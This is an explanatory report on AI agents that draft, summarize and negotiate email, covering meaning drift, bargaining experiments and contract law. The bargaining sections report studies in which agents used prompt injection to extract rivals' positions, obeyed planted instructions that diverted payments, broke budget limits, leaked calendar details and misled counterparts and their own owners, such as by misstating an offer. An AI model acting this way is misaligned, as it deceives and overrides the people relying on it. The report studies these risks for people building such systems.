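That is far less growth than in the buyer's example, where 30 words became 220. Physicians often cut the drafts before sending them. In one case, a physician kept only the first sentence of a 103-word draft and sent a 59-word reply. Expansion may therefore depend heavily on how carefully people edit, and a buyer who approves drafts at a glance would remove less.

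Other hospital studies had similar main findings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages and that time savings were inconsistent. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of cases. Those who kept much of its text spent less time writing, but the extra time they spent reading offset the gain.

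People may also pick up the habit of writing at length. Fortune (2025) describes a study from Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, in which people wrote ads for Facebook Marketplace. Their ads averaged 33 characters at first and 87 after they had seen ChatGPT's versions. This is weak evidence about email, because the first ads were very short and buyers may well want more detail than fits in 33 characters.

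### Surveys about low-quality AI work

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance and leaves a colleague to finish the job. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* includes both lengthy reports and "overly tightened summaries" in its definition, so the term can apply both to an agent that writes a long email and to the agent that summarizes it. In September 2025, BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each case took an average of two hours to deal with.

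BetterUp converts this into $186 a month per employee and about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who received workslop. If it applied to everyone, the annual total would be about $22 million. Both figures depend on people's memories of how long they spent and their guesses about which work came from AI. The survey covers reports, slides and code as well as email. It shows that workslop annoys many workers, but it doesn't measure whether their email has grown.

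### What expansion and summaries can add

Longer emails aren't always inflated, because inflation here means growth without a matching increase in what the reader learns. If the buyer's agent looks up the product code and delivery address and adds them to her email, the supplier doesn't have to ask for them. An email asking for those details and another answering it would probably take the buyer and the supplier more time than the extra lines.

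Courtesy can be useful too, even if a summary drops it. Some of the San Diego physicians found the drafts "overly nice", but others valued the empathetic tone, and one said it felt better to send such a message. A patient who reads the whole reply may also appreciate the tone. For people writing in a second language, such as Feng, who uses an AI assistant to write in English, expansion can provide the fluent sentences a reader expects. A 30-word note from a native speaker looks efficient, but two grammatical mistakes in the same note might make a supplier doubt the order.

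Summaries are most useful when different readers need different parts of an email. Suppose the buyer's email goes to the sales manager, the warehouse and the accounts department. Their agents can pick out the price, the delivery entrance and the invoice instructions, respectively. Reading all three 25-word summaries takes about 19 seconds, compared with 165 seconds for three people to read the whole email. Siegler hopes that agents will do this for the entire inbox, reducing it to a list of tasks.

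The buyer's agent could also put the buyer's original note at the top of the email and the supporting details below it. The sales manager could then read the note in eight seconds, and the warehouse could read on for the full delivery address.

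## How meaning changes between the sender's note and the reader's summary

Drafting and summarizing agents can also change what an email means. In the supplier example, agents rewrite the terms four times between the buyer's note and her summary of the reply. Suppose the supplier adds a sentence about delivery, so his note reads "£12 only if paid within 10 days. Should manage 14 March." The table shows an invented exchange in which each text sounds reasonable by itself.

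| Step | Resulting text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's note to email | "Could you supply 400 units at £12 by 14 March, on our usual 30-day payment terms? A week later is fine if the price holds." | Adds 30-day payment terms |
| Email to supplier's summary | "Wants 400 units at £12 by 14 March, with 30 days to pay." | Drops the extra week |
| Supplier's note to reply | "We can offer £12 a unit for payment within 10 days, and we will deliver by 14 March." | Turns "should manage" into "will" |
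| Reply to buyer's summary | "Supplier agrees to £12 and will deliver by 14 March." | Drops the 10-day condition |

The buyer now thinks she has a price of £12 and a firm delivery date. If she pays after three weeks, the supplier may ask for more money. He might also pay for a faster courier to meet the date, because his summary left out the week she was willing to wait.

The 30-day payment terms are the hardest of these errors to catch. The buyer's note didn't mention payment, so her agent filled the gap with a common business phrase. The supplier's summary repeats the phrase accurately, so he wouldn't find the error by checking the summary against the email. He would need to see the buyer's note, which never left her software. He may even have set his ten-day condition in response to a request she didn't make.

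The buyer could have caught the error by reading her draft before sending it, and the supplier could have found the extra week by opening her email, but neither can check every step from her note to the supplier's summary.

### How often several terms survive

Let p be the chance that a rewrite keeps a given item, such as the price or the delivery date. If every item has the same chance and errors are independent, k items all survive n rewrites with probability p^(kn). With p = 0.95, the results for four rewrites are

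one item: 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

five items: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An item goes through all four rewrites only if it travels to the other person and back, as when the buyer relies on her summary of the reply to confirm the delivery date. The buyer's note goes through two rewrites to become the supplier's summary. A single item survives both 90 percent of the time, and a set of five items survives intact 60 percent of the time.

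Real errors may cluster in some rewrites. If a bad rewrite lost all five items and a good one lost none, all five would survive four rewrites 81 percent of the time, rather than 36 percent. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) gives some reason to expect this clustering. In its tests of long document-editing tasks, leading models made sparse but severe errors that damaged an average of 25 percent of the content over 20 interactions.

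Agents can also repair errors, for example by rereading the earlier emails. If each later rewrite restored a missing item half the time, an item would be present after four rewrites about 91 percent of the time. The formula also leaves out additions, so the invented payment terms would not lower the survival rate, because they remove nothing from the buyer's note.

### Text passed repeatedly through language models

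Nobody seems to have tracked how meaning changes in real email as a sender's note becomes a draft and then a summary. The closest experiments copy the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes experiments in which models in a chain rewrote each other's text while researchers measured its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Small biases could build up over a chain and pull texts toward typical values, more strongly for toxicity than for length. These measures are little help in judging whether details such as a price or a date are preserved.

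*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well facts were preserved when small models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten trips through Thai, the story had a bus with a $50,000 fine, and after 100 trips, a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same, but its currency and what it described changed. Facts changed much less with translation through French, with stricter instructions, or with less random word choice.

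Newer models still lose a lot of information when their task is to select what matters. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 steps, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received only the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and retained an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 items. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. When they then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, it recovered almost none of what had been lost.

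Some kinds of information lasted much longer than others. The place name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually survived too. Hedges had a half-life of one step, and durations, percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three steps. This suggests that "400 units" and "£12" are more likely to survive than "within 10 days". But the article had only one duration, "two years", and the researchers didn't track conditions as a category.

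Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got far better results by telling models to pass on everything. Each brief contained 12 facts, such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, and went through six steps. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in all five formats Zeng tried, and it kept every fact when also told to copy names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), kept between 61 and 82 percent, depending on the format. That averages 92 to 97 percent per step, so the 0.95 in the arithmetic is realistic for a small model but pessimistic for a stronger one with these instructions.

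The instructions probably explain much of the difference between these two experiments, though the texts and models also differed. A summarizing agent's job is closer to Ghafouri and Ferrara's task, because a summary has to leave something out. A drafting agent doesn't have to leave anything out, but it may have other aims, such as sounding friendly or persuasive. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents turned technical reports into advertisements. A model compared the advertisements with the reports and found medium to high drift in all five groups. Since advertising copy is supposed to differ from a technical report, this is weak evidence about ordinary email.

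Zeng also tested whether an error already in a message would persist. In chains of the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong but plausible one after the third step. The wrong name remained after the sixth step in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in matching, unaltered chains. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so the model had no basis for correcting it. The supplier's agent likewise has no basis for correcting a mistake in "our usual 30-day payment terms" unless it can look up an earlier order.

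### Hedges that become promises

A model can remove a hedge even when it doesn't need to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. Plain paraphrases changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of scientific sentences, and newspaper-style rewrites changed up to 75 percent. For radiology sentences, the range was 13 to 38 percent. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often.

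A larger model may not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed how certain the findings sounded in 56 percent of its newspaper-style rewrites, compared with 75 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but OpenAI's larger model did no better than its smallest. Human journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24 percent of cases, although the journalists wrote under different conditions.

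These figures probably overstate the risk in email. Belem and colleagues found that when models rewrote or summarized whole documents, they changed 15 to 25 percent of the claims in scientific abstracts and only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in radiology reports. But the researchers had not checked their whole-document method against human judgments, and even for single sentences, people often disagreed about which version sounded more certain.

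The effect can build up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that had become more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five. But firm statements can soften too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and all ten drifted toward moderate confidence over 100 steps. If a summary softened the supplier's statement that £12 was his final price, the buyer might read it as an opening offer.

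A formal hedge may be more likely to survive a summary than a conversational one. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions and found that compression mostly removed conversational hedges, not formal ones. "Should manage 14 March" is conversational, so the supplier might do better to write "14 March, subject to confirmation from the warehouse". This is a guess based on video transcripts in another language, but the longer phrase takes him only a few more seconds to write.

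An agent that remembers earlier conversations can carry the error into later threads. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which four models extracted facts from conversations for an agent's memory. Each model turned tentative remarks into plain statements in at least four of five cases. In another test, with 12 subjects, rumors became plain facts in 11 of 12 cases, but remarks with "probably" never did. If the buyer's agent stored "supplier delivers by 14 March" as a fact, it could plan her next purchase around a date the supplier had only hoped to meet.

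### What summaries leave out and what drafts add

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarize patients' records, and people check these summaries closely. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find missing information to be the most common failure. The paper's program learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models became common, then looks for important information missing from a new summary. Each check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. A similar program might work for email, but a provider would first need examples showing which terms people care about.

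Meetings and chats resemble email more closely than medical records do. *What's Wrong?* (2024) sorts the errors in 169 meeting summaries into nine types, but those summaries came from older models such as GPT-3.5. A newer error classification for dialogue, *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), includes missed turns, distorted viewpoints and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. In an email summary, a wrong attribution could make the ten-day condition look like the buyer's offer. GPT-5 was good at detecting missed turns and distorted viewpoints but somewhat weaker at detecting wrong attributions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected well.

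A check that looks only at what a summary contains can easily miss omissions. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) includes a test of whether a summary correctly describes any promise made to the customer, but the test doesn't check whether the summary includes every promise. The supplier's summary of his own reply would pass even if it left out the delivery date.

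Summaries can also make a limited claim broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined this in scientific texts, where a finding about some participants in a study can become a claim about people in general. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes other errors, including a GPT summary that reversed a finding and a Claude summary that named Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, when the paper had used Krippendorff's alpha. A similar substitution in the buyer's summary could turn ten days into the more usual thirty.

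*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) contains instructions for writing news articles designed to induce such errors in a model. Some articles leave out details that a model might fill in, such as the size of a payment. Others put two similar claims next to each other so that a model might merge them. The buyer's note similarly omits the payment terms. The supplier's note puts a payment condition next to a delivery date, and an agent might combine them into a promise to deliver by 14 March if the buyer pays within ten days.

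The best evidence about drafting comes from essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In its user study, extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Emails are shorter and usually have a more definite purpose, but a model might still turn a buyer's note of "no, too expensive" into an email that sounds open to discussion.

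### Sending the note with the email

Putting the buyer's note above the long email lets the supplier or his agent compare the two. The agent could then point out that the 30-day payment terms appear only in the email. The summarizing agent has to show the note word for word, because otherwise it would be rewriting the note as well.

The buyer may not want to send everything she types. Sending a note such as "£12, but I'd go to £13 if he insists" would reveal her limit, so the software needs a separate place for private instructions. If the note and the email disagreed, the supplier would also have to ask which version she meant. Whether altered terms bind anyone is a separate question.

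One experiment supports going back to the original text. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less this way than when a single agent played eight times and kept its full history. Liu then let each note's writer read the record of every earlier game, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the stronger models, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the lost learning in the games where the loss was greatest.

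For email, this suggests summarizing the stored thread afresh each time. Nylas recommends summarizing older messages in long threads, but these summaries could repeat old mistakes if the program builds each one from the previous summary. Even a fresh summary can't correct an error the sender's agent made while drafting, because the stored thread doesn't include the sender's notes.

### Quoting the source and listing the terms

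A summary can also show the original sentence behind each point. Two experimental email tools already link replies to the original text. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a tool that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions and highlights the relevant passage when the user clicks a question. The tool in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) lets the user select a sentence in the email and reply to it directly.

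If the buyer's summary quoted the email for each point, "Supplier agrees to £12" would come with the sentence "We can offer £12 a unit for payment within 10 days", and she would see the condition. An ordinary program could confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the email. Quoting wouldn't help if the supplier's agent had put the condition in the next sentence, or if the summary left out a point altogether. It also wouldn't expose the invented payment terms, because the buyer's email does contain them.

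A separate list of dates, sums and conditions makes omissions easier to notice. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), the summarization instructions require exact names, dates and amounts, along with commitments, deadlines and scheduled follow-ups. A list for orders could have a line for payment terms that reads "not stated" when the email doesn't mention them. The buyer's agent could use the same list before drafting an email, and ask her for any missing payment terms instead of supplying them itself.

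Lists can hide the connection between terms. If a supplier offers a price of £12 on condition of payment within 10 days, listing "Price: £12" and "Payment: 10 days" separately makes them look like two settled points. The condition should stay on the same line as the price.

Zeng's results suggest that fixed fields help most in long chains. After one step, the small model kept 80 percent of the facts when it used fixed fields and 96 percent when told to write exact prose. Over the next five steps, it lost another 5 percentage points with fixed fields and about 14 with prose. Since an email usually reaches its reader after two rewrites, exact prose would probably preserve more, even if a list is easier to check.

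Instructions work less well for hedges than for facts. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 51 to 40 percent. The remaining changes, however, raised and lowered certainty about equally often. If the supplier hasn't confirmed a delivery date, both agents are safer copying his words, "should manage 14 March", than rephrasing them.

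## What happens when agents on both sides bargain

A replying agent can choose the terms of a deal itself, whereas a drafting agent works from terms its owner chose and can misstate them. Suppose the buyer and the supplier let their agents settle the order for 400 units. The buyer tells her agent to aim for £12 a unit and pay no more than £13, and the supplier tells his agent to accept no less than £11.40. Any price between £11.40 and £13 is acceptable to both owners, and the difference between those limits is worth £640 over the order. If the agents settle at £12.80, both have followed their instructions, but the supplier gets £560 of that £640 and the buyer gets £80.

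Conditions make an offer harder to judge. If the buyer's firm borrows at 9 percent a year, paying after 30 days instead of 10 saves it about £24, or 6p a unit. Paying £12 a unit after 10 days therefore costs about the same as paying £12.06 after 30. Her agent needs the value of the extra time to make that comparison, and few people would put that in a note. It may have to guess from what she accepted earlier in the thread.

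The buyer also has to tell her agent how much it may decide alone. She could let it accept any price up to £12 and ask her about higher ones. If she mentions only the £13 limit, the agent may treat every price below that as good enough.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, judges agents by whether they advance their owners' economic interests. An agent can fail by this standard if it gives value to the other side, loses value through delay, or accepts a deal worse than no deal.

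### How two agents know they have agreed

Most experiments have a way to establish whether the agents have agreed, which email lacks. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents bargain over prices in a chat, and after each round a separate model decides whether the buyer's agent has accepted, refused or continued bargaining. In a scheduling task from *MASBench* (2026), a neutral agent reads the conversation after each round and decides whether the others have reached a consensus.

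In an email thread, each agent has to decide for itself whether the two sides have agreed, and on what terms. Suppose the supplier's agent writes, "£12 works for us with payment within 10 days", and the buyer's agent answers, "Great, we look forward to delivery on 14 March". The buyer's agent might record an agreement on price and date, while the supplier's agent records one that also includes payment within 10 days. Both then stop writing, so the thread looks finished. Whether anything in it binds either owner is a legal question.

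A2A, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, would at least give the negotiation a formal end. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that it does not address whether the negotiated terms are fair, efficient or resistant to manipulation.

### Broken budgets and first offers

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model bargained against every other model and against itself. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below cost. Both had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits, but every model sometimes accepted one.

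| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No agent exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. Two of the five budgets were so low that the seller could not make a profit, so the rates would probably be lower with ordinary budgets. All nine models also date from mid-2025 or earlier. An ordinary program could prevent most such errors by comparing the price with the limit before the agent sends an acceptance.

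That check would not help when the budget is generous. When buyers' agents could spend 20 percent more than the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price to match.

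Even when they didn't overpay, agents with larger budgets generally negotiated smaller discounts. Across budgets, the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. The buyer might therefore do better to tell her agent that the limit is £12 and reveal the extra pound only if the supplier refuses.

Agents can also settle too early by taking the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market.

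These percentages don't measure how much the habit harmed customers. In a related test of whether agents preferred the businesses at the top of a list, the researchers used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also identical, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. The tests with more choice provide better evidence of harm. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

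The order of arrival could matter more in email, where an agent often starts work as soon as a message arrives. A supplier whose agent sends a quote in seconds could have a deal before a competitor has read the inquiry. The buyer could avoid this by telling her agent to collect quotes until Friday and then compare them.

### Deals that fall through

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 participants each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then bargained with every other one over a chair, a rental and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the competition tested their owners' instructions rather than the models. This version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, while MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the version published in a journal.

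Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached more deals but got less from each one. Agents with assertive instructions got more when they reached a deal. So a buyer who plans to be away has to decide in advance whether she would rather risk paying a high price or ending up with no order. The agent with the best combined results reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. Some of its failures to reach a deal may have been sensible, since every agent was free to walk away.

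Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among models. As a seller, GPT-4o mini made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales, while GPT-3.5 completed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and volume and earned about 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Some buyers' agents, mostly weaker models with low budgets, kept asking for discounts after the seller's agent had stated its lowest price, until the software ended the chat at 30 rounds.

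The competition agent that gained the most for itself used prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction. It got other agents to reveal their positions, then challenged any offer that was worse than what they had revealed. Those agents rated the experience poorly, so it did not win overall. Bansal and colleagues also put false instructions in business descriptions. These instructions often diverted all payments from agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such text would be easy to hide in an email that only software reads.

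### When one side has a better model

Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent by comparing negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Weaker buying agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and weaker selling agents received 7 to 14 percent less. On the £4,800 order, the same percentages would cost the buyer up to about £100 and the supplier about £330 to £680. The comparison used only 39 cases, with an average price of around $1.4 million, so the most expensive items probably had a large influence on the results.

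Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and owners. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than 10 minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then traded on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting them. In the version for which employees later exchanged the items, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, the employees rated the deals as fair.

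The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, large differences given the median price of $12. People with Opus also made about two more deals than people with Haiku. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, but only $38 when Haiku was.

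Owners rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. But these people had seen the results of all four markets, whereas the owner of an email agent sees one deal and has nothing to compare it with.

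Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in this experiment, even though instructions mattered in the competition. This may be because the competitors had time to test and revise their instructions, while Anthropic based its instructions on a short interview. The sample may also have been too small to show a modest effect.

Some agents also made things up. In a discussion about spending a day with an employee's dog, one agent explained its late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. That was harmless, but if a supplier's agent invented a warehouse problem to explain a late delivery, the buyer might plan around a problem that didn't exist. Anthropic says the experiment's lack of human involvement doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use agents.

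### How an owner's involvement changes the result

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that an owner who stays involved usually gets a better price. They compared 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In half the runs, an agent had its owner's preferences in its instructions and bargained alone. In the other half, it could consult an owner, played by another model, who also had to consent to the final deal. The other side's owner was absent in every run.

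When an agent consulted its owner, its side's payout rose by an average of 13.7 percent. The gain was 35.8 percent in a game about the price of one item, but it was not significant in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods. Orders that involve both a price and payment terms may be more like those two games. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gain across all seven games was also too small to distinguish from chance.

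An owner who took part only in the initial consultation gained 7.0 percent, and one who always replied with something like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. The buyer could therefore get a good part of the benefit by answering her agent's questions before it sends the first email. But in a negotiation over price alone, the supplier loses whatever she gains. If both owners took part, the gains might cancel out, but the experiment didn't test that.

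Involving the owner also made the agents less honest. They were about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for example by inventing other buyers. In 14.3 percent of the games, they misled or pressured their own owner. One agent told its owner that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another model identified these cases, so the rates depend on its judgment. The behavior didn't improve the agents' results, and it persisted when the owner sent only neutral messages. If the buyer relies on her agent's account of the thread, she could approve a deal that differs from the one in it.

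### What may change in email

While the supplier's agent waits days for the buyer's answer, it may offer the same 400 units to someone else in another thread, a problem that two agents taking turns in a chat don't have. Agents made this kind of mistake in *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests agents in a market between consumers. Under deadline pressure, the number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and the share of completed purchases that involved a seller's false or conflicting promise rose from 14 to 19 percent. In 161 of the 170 such purchases made under a deadline, the seller had also promised the item to another buyer. The share involving false or conflicting promises didn't rise in the market based on GPT-5.5, so a better model may avoid the error. The supplier could also require his agent to check a single record of unsold stock before making any offer.

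An email thread can also cover several matters, whereas the experiments define what the agents may negotiate. Pan and colleagues counted it as misbehavior when an agent offered a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work, because future work wasn't part of the game. In email, the same offer could be good business or go well beyond what the owner wanted. Suppose the buyer's thread also contains her complaint about a damaged delivery. Her agent might drop the complaint in return for 20p off the price without breaking a £13 limit. Longer threads also contain more information that an agent could reveal, such as last year's price or a forwarded budget.

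An email agent may not know whether it is writing to a person or another program. A friendly manner is probably the safer choice either way. In the competition, 259 people also bargained with the agents, and their impressions of the agents correlated moderately (0.54) with other agents' impressions. A prompt injection would just look strange to a person.

The disadvantage of using a weaker model should carry over to email, since it appeared in two quite different experiments and doesn't seem to depend on fast replies. The size of the disadvantage could be very different between firms that trade regularly. The competition had only single encounters, so an agent lost nothing later by annoying the other side. In regular trade, a supplier who has accepted £11.40 once might ask for £13.50 next time, or stop answering.

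### Scheduling between two assistants

Scheduling is probably the most common task that two assistants will settle by email, and the stakes are usually low. The two people mostly want the same result and can move a badly timed meeting. *CalBench* (2026) therefore treats scheduling as cooperation between agents with private calendars. The agents have to agree on a time, disturb other appointments as little as possible and avoid conflicting commitments. There seems to be no published test of two scheduling assistants arranging a meeting by email.

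Email's delays force a choice between speed and privacy. Suppose the supplier has a 40 percent chance of being free at any time that the buyer's agent suggests. With one suggestion per email, the agent needs an average of 2.5 emails to find a time. With three suggestions, the chance that at least one suits him is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

and the average falls to about 1.3 emails. If each answer takes a day, the buyer saves more than a day. But her agent has to keep three times free while it waits, and the supplier learns more about her calendar.

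An agent can reveal much more if the other side keeps asking. In a conversation from *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an agent with calendar access lists free times for another agent, which then asks what kinds of meetings can move. The first agent declines at first. The other replies that it would understand if there were no examples to share, and the first agent then says that meetings with the marketing and development teams are flexible. A supplier who learned this could push for a time that suits them.

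Calendars may be less sensitive than the other files an assistant can open. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an assistant has to invite another company to a meeting and summarize the notes from the last one. The notes mention possible legal action against the outside guests, so the assistant must send the notes only to colleagues. The test has only one assistant, but a second assistant that asked about the agenda would give the first another chance to leak the notes.

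The buyer could reduce the risk by giving her scheduling agent only a list of free and busy times, without titles or notes. The agent would then have less to reveal, though it would have to ask her whether an existing appointment could move.

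## Whether an agreement that neither person read is binding

A contract can bind two people who never read it. In many countries this is true even if software wrote and sent every message on both sides. It is often less clear what the terms are, and whether a person can escape them if their software made a mistake.

### How a contract forms by email

England, Singapore, Canada and the United States mostly share the same basic rules for forming a contract, which come from the common law that judges have built up case by case. One side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each promises something of value. Both must intend to be legally bound, which courts usually presume between businesses. An offer has to be definite enough that a plain "yes" completes the deal. A buyer who emails "Could you supply 400 units at £12?" is probably only inquiring, but a supplier who replies "We can offer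 £12 a unit for payment within 10 days" is probably making an offer.

Courts judge what the two sides agreed from their outward conduct, so they ask how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood the email, not what the sender privately meant. The buyer's note and the supplier's summary count for little because the other person never saw them. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades between two programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) warned of "intolerable uncertainty" if people could undo an apparent agreement by proving a private misunderstanding.

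The main exception applies when the other side knows about the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. The trade and the earlier negotiations had always used prices per piece, so the buyer must have realized the mistake and could not hold the sellers to their offer.

People are usually bound by agreements they accepted without reading. In another English case, *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held that she was bound by its terms. A buyer who approves her agent's email after only glancing at it is in much the same position.

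Someone who ignores an offer has more protection, because silence doesn't normally count as acceptance. If a supplier sends a buyer several offers and she never answers, she normally owes him nothing. She loses that protection if she lets an agent answer for her.

Some contracts also need a signature, but software can supply one. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English court decided that the name and contact details a lawyer's email program automatically added to his message counted as his signature on an agreement about land.

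### Whose message it is when a program sends it

The law of agency already covers people who make contracts for others. An employee of the buyer's firm might agree to pay £13.50 a unit when her limit is £13. The contract still binds the firm if it had led the supplier to believe that she could agree to such a price and nobody had told him about the limit. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person. The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. On this view, an email from the buyer's agent is her own email, and her private £13 limit protects her no more than it would if an employee had exceeded it.

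English judges reached a similar result without a special statute. In a 2007 case, insurers had let brokers use software that calculated quotes and issued policies under criteria the insurers had set. The High Court decided that the insurers had thereby undertaken to honor what the software produced, so a policy bound the insurer even before the insurer knew about it. A supplier who invites customers to email an orders mailbox that an AI agent answers has arguably made the same commitment.

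The case is harder when an agent does something its owner never asked for. Suppose the buyer only wanted summaries, but her agent also accepted the supplier's offer. She can argue that she never used it to make contracts. The supplier can argue that she gave it access to her mailbox, and that an acceptance from her usual address looked genuine. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the result might depend on whether she had seen the agent send mail before.

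### The American statutes

The most direct American rule is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for state legislatures. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer.

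Section 14 removes one objection to the contract, but there must still be an offer and an acceptance. It also leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, including whether the buyer has 10 or 30 days to pay.

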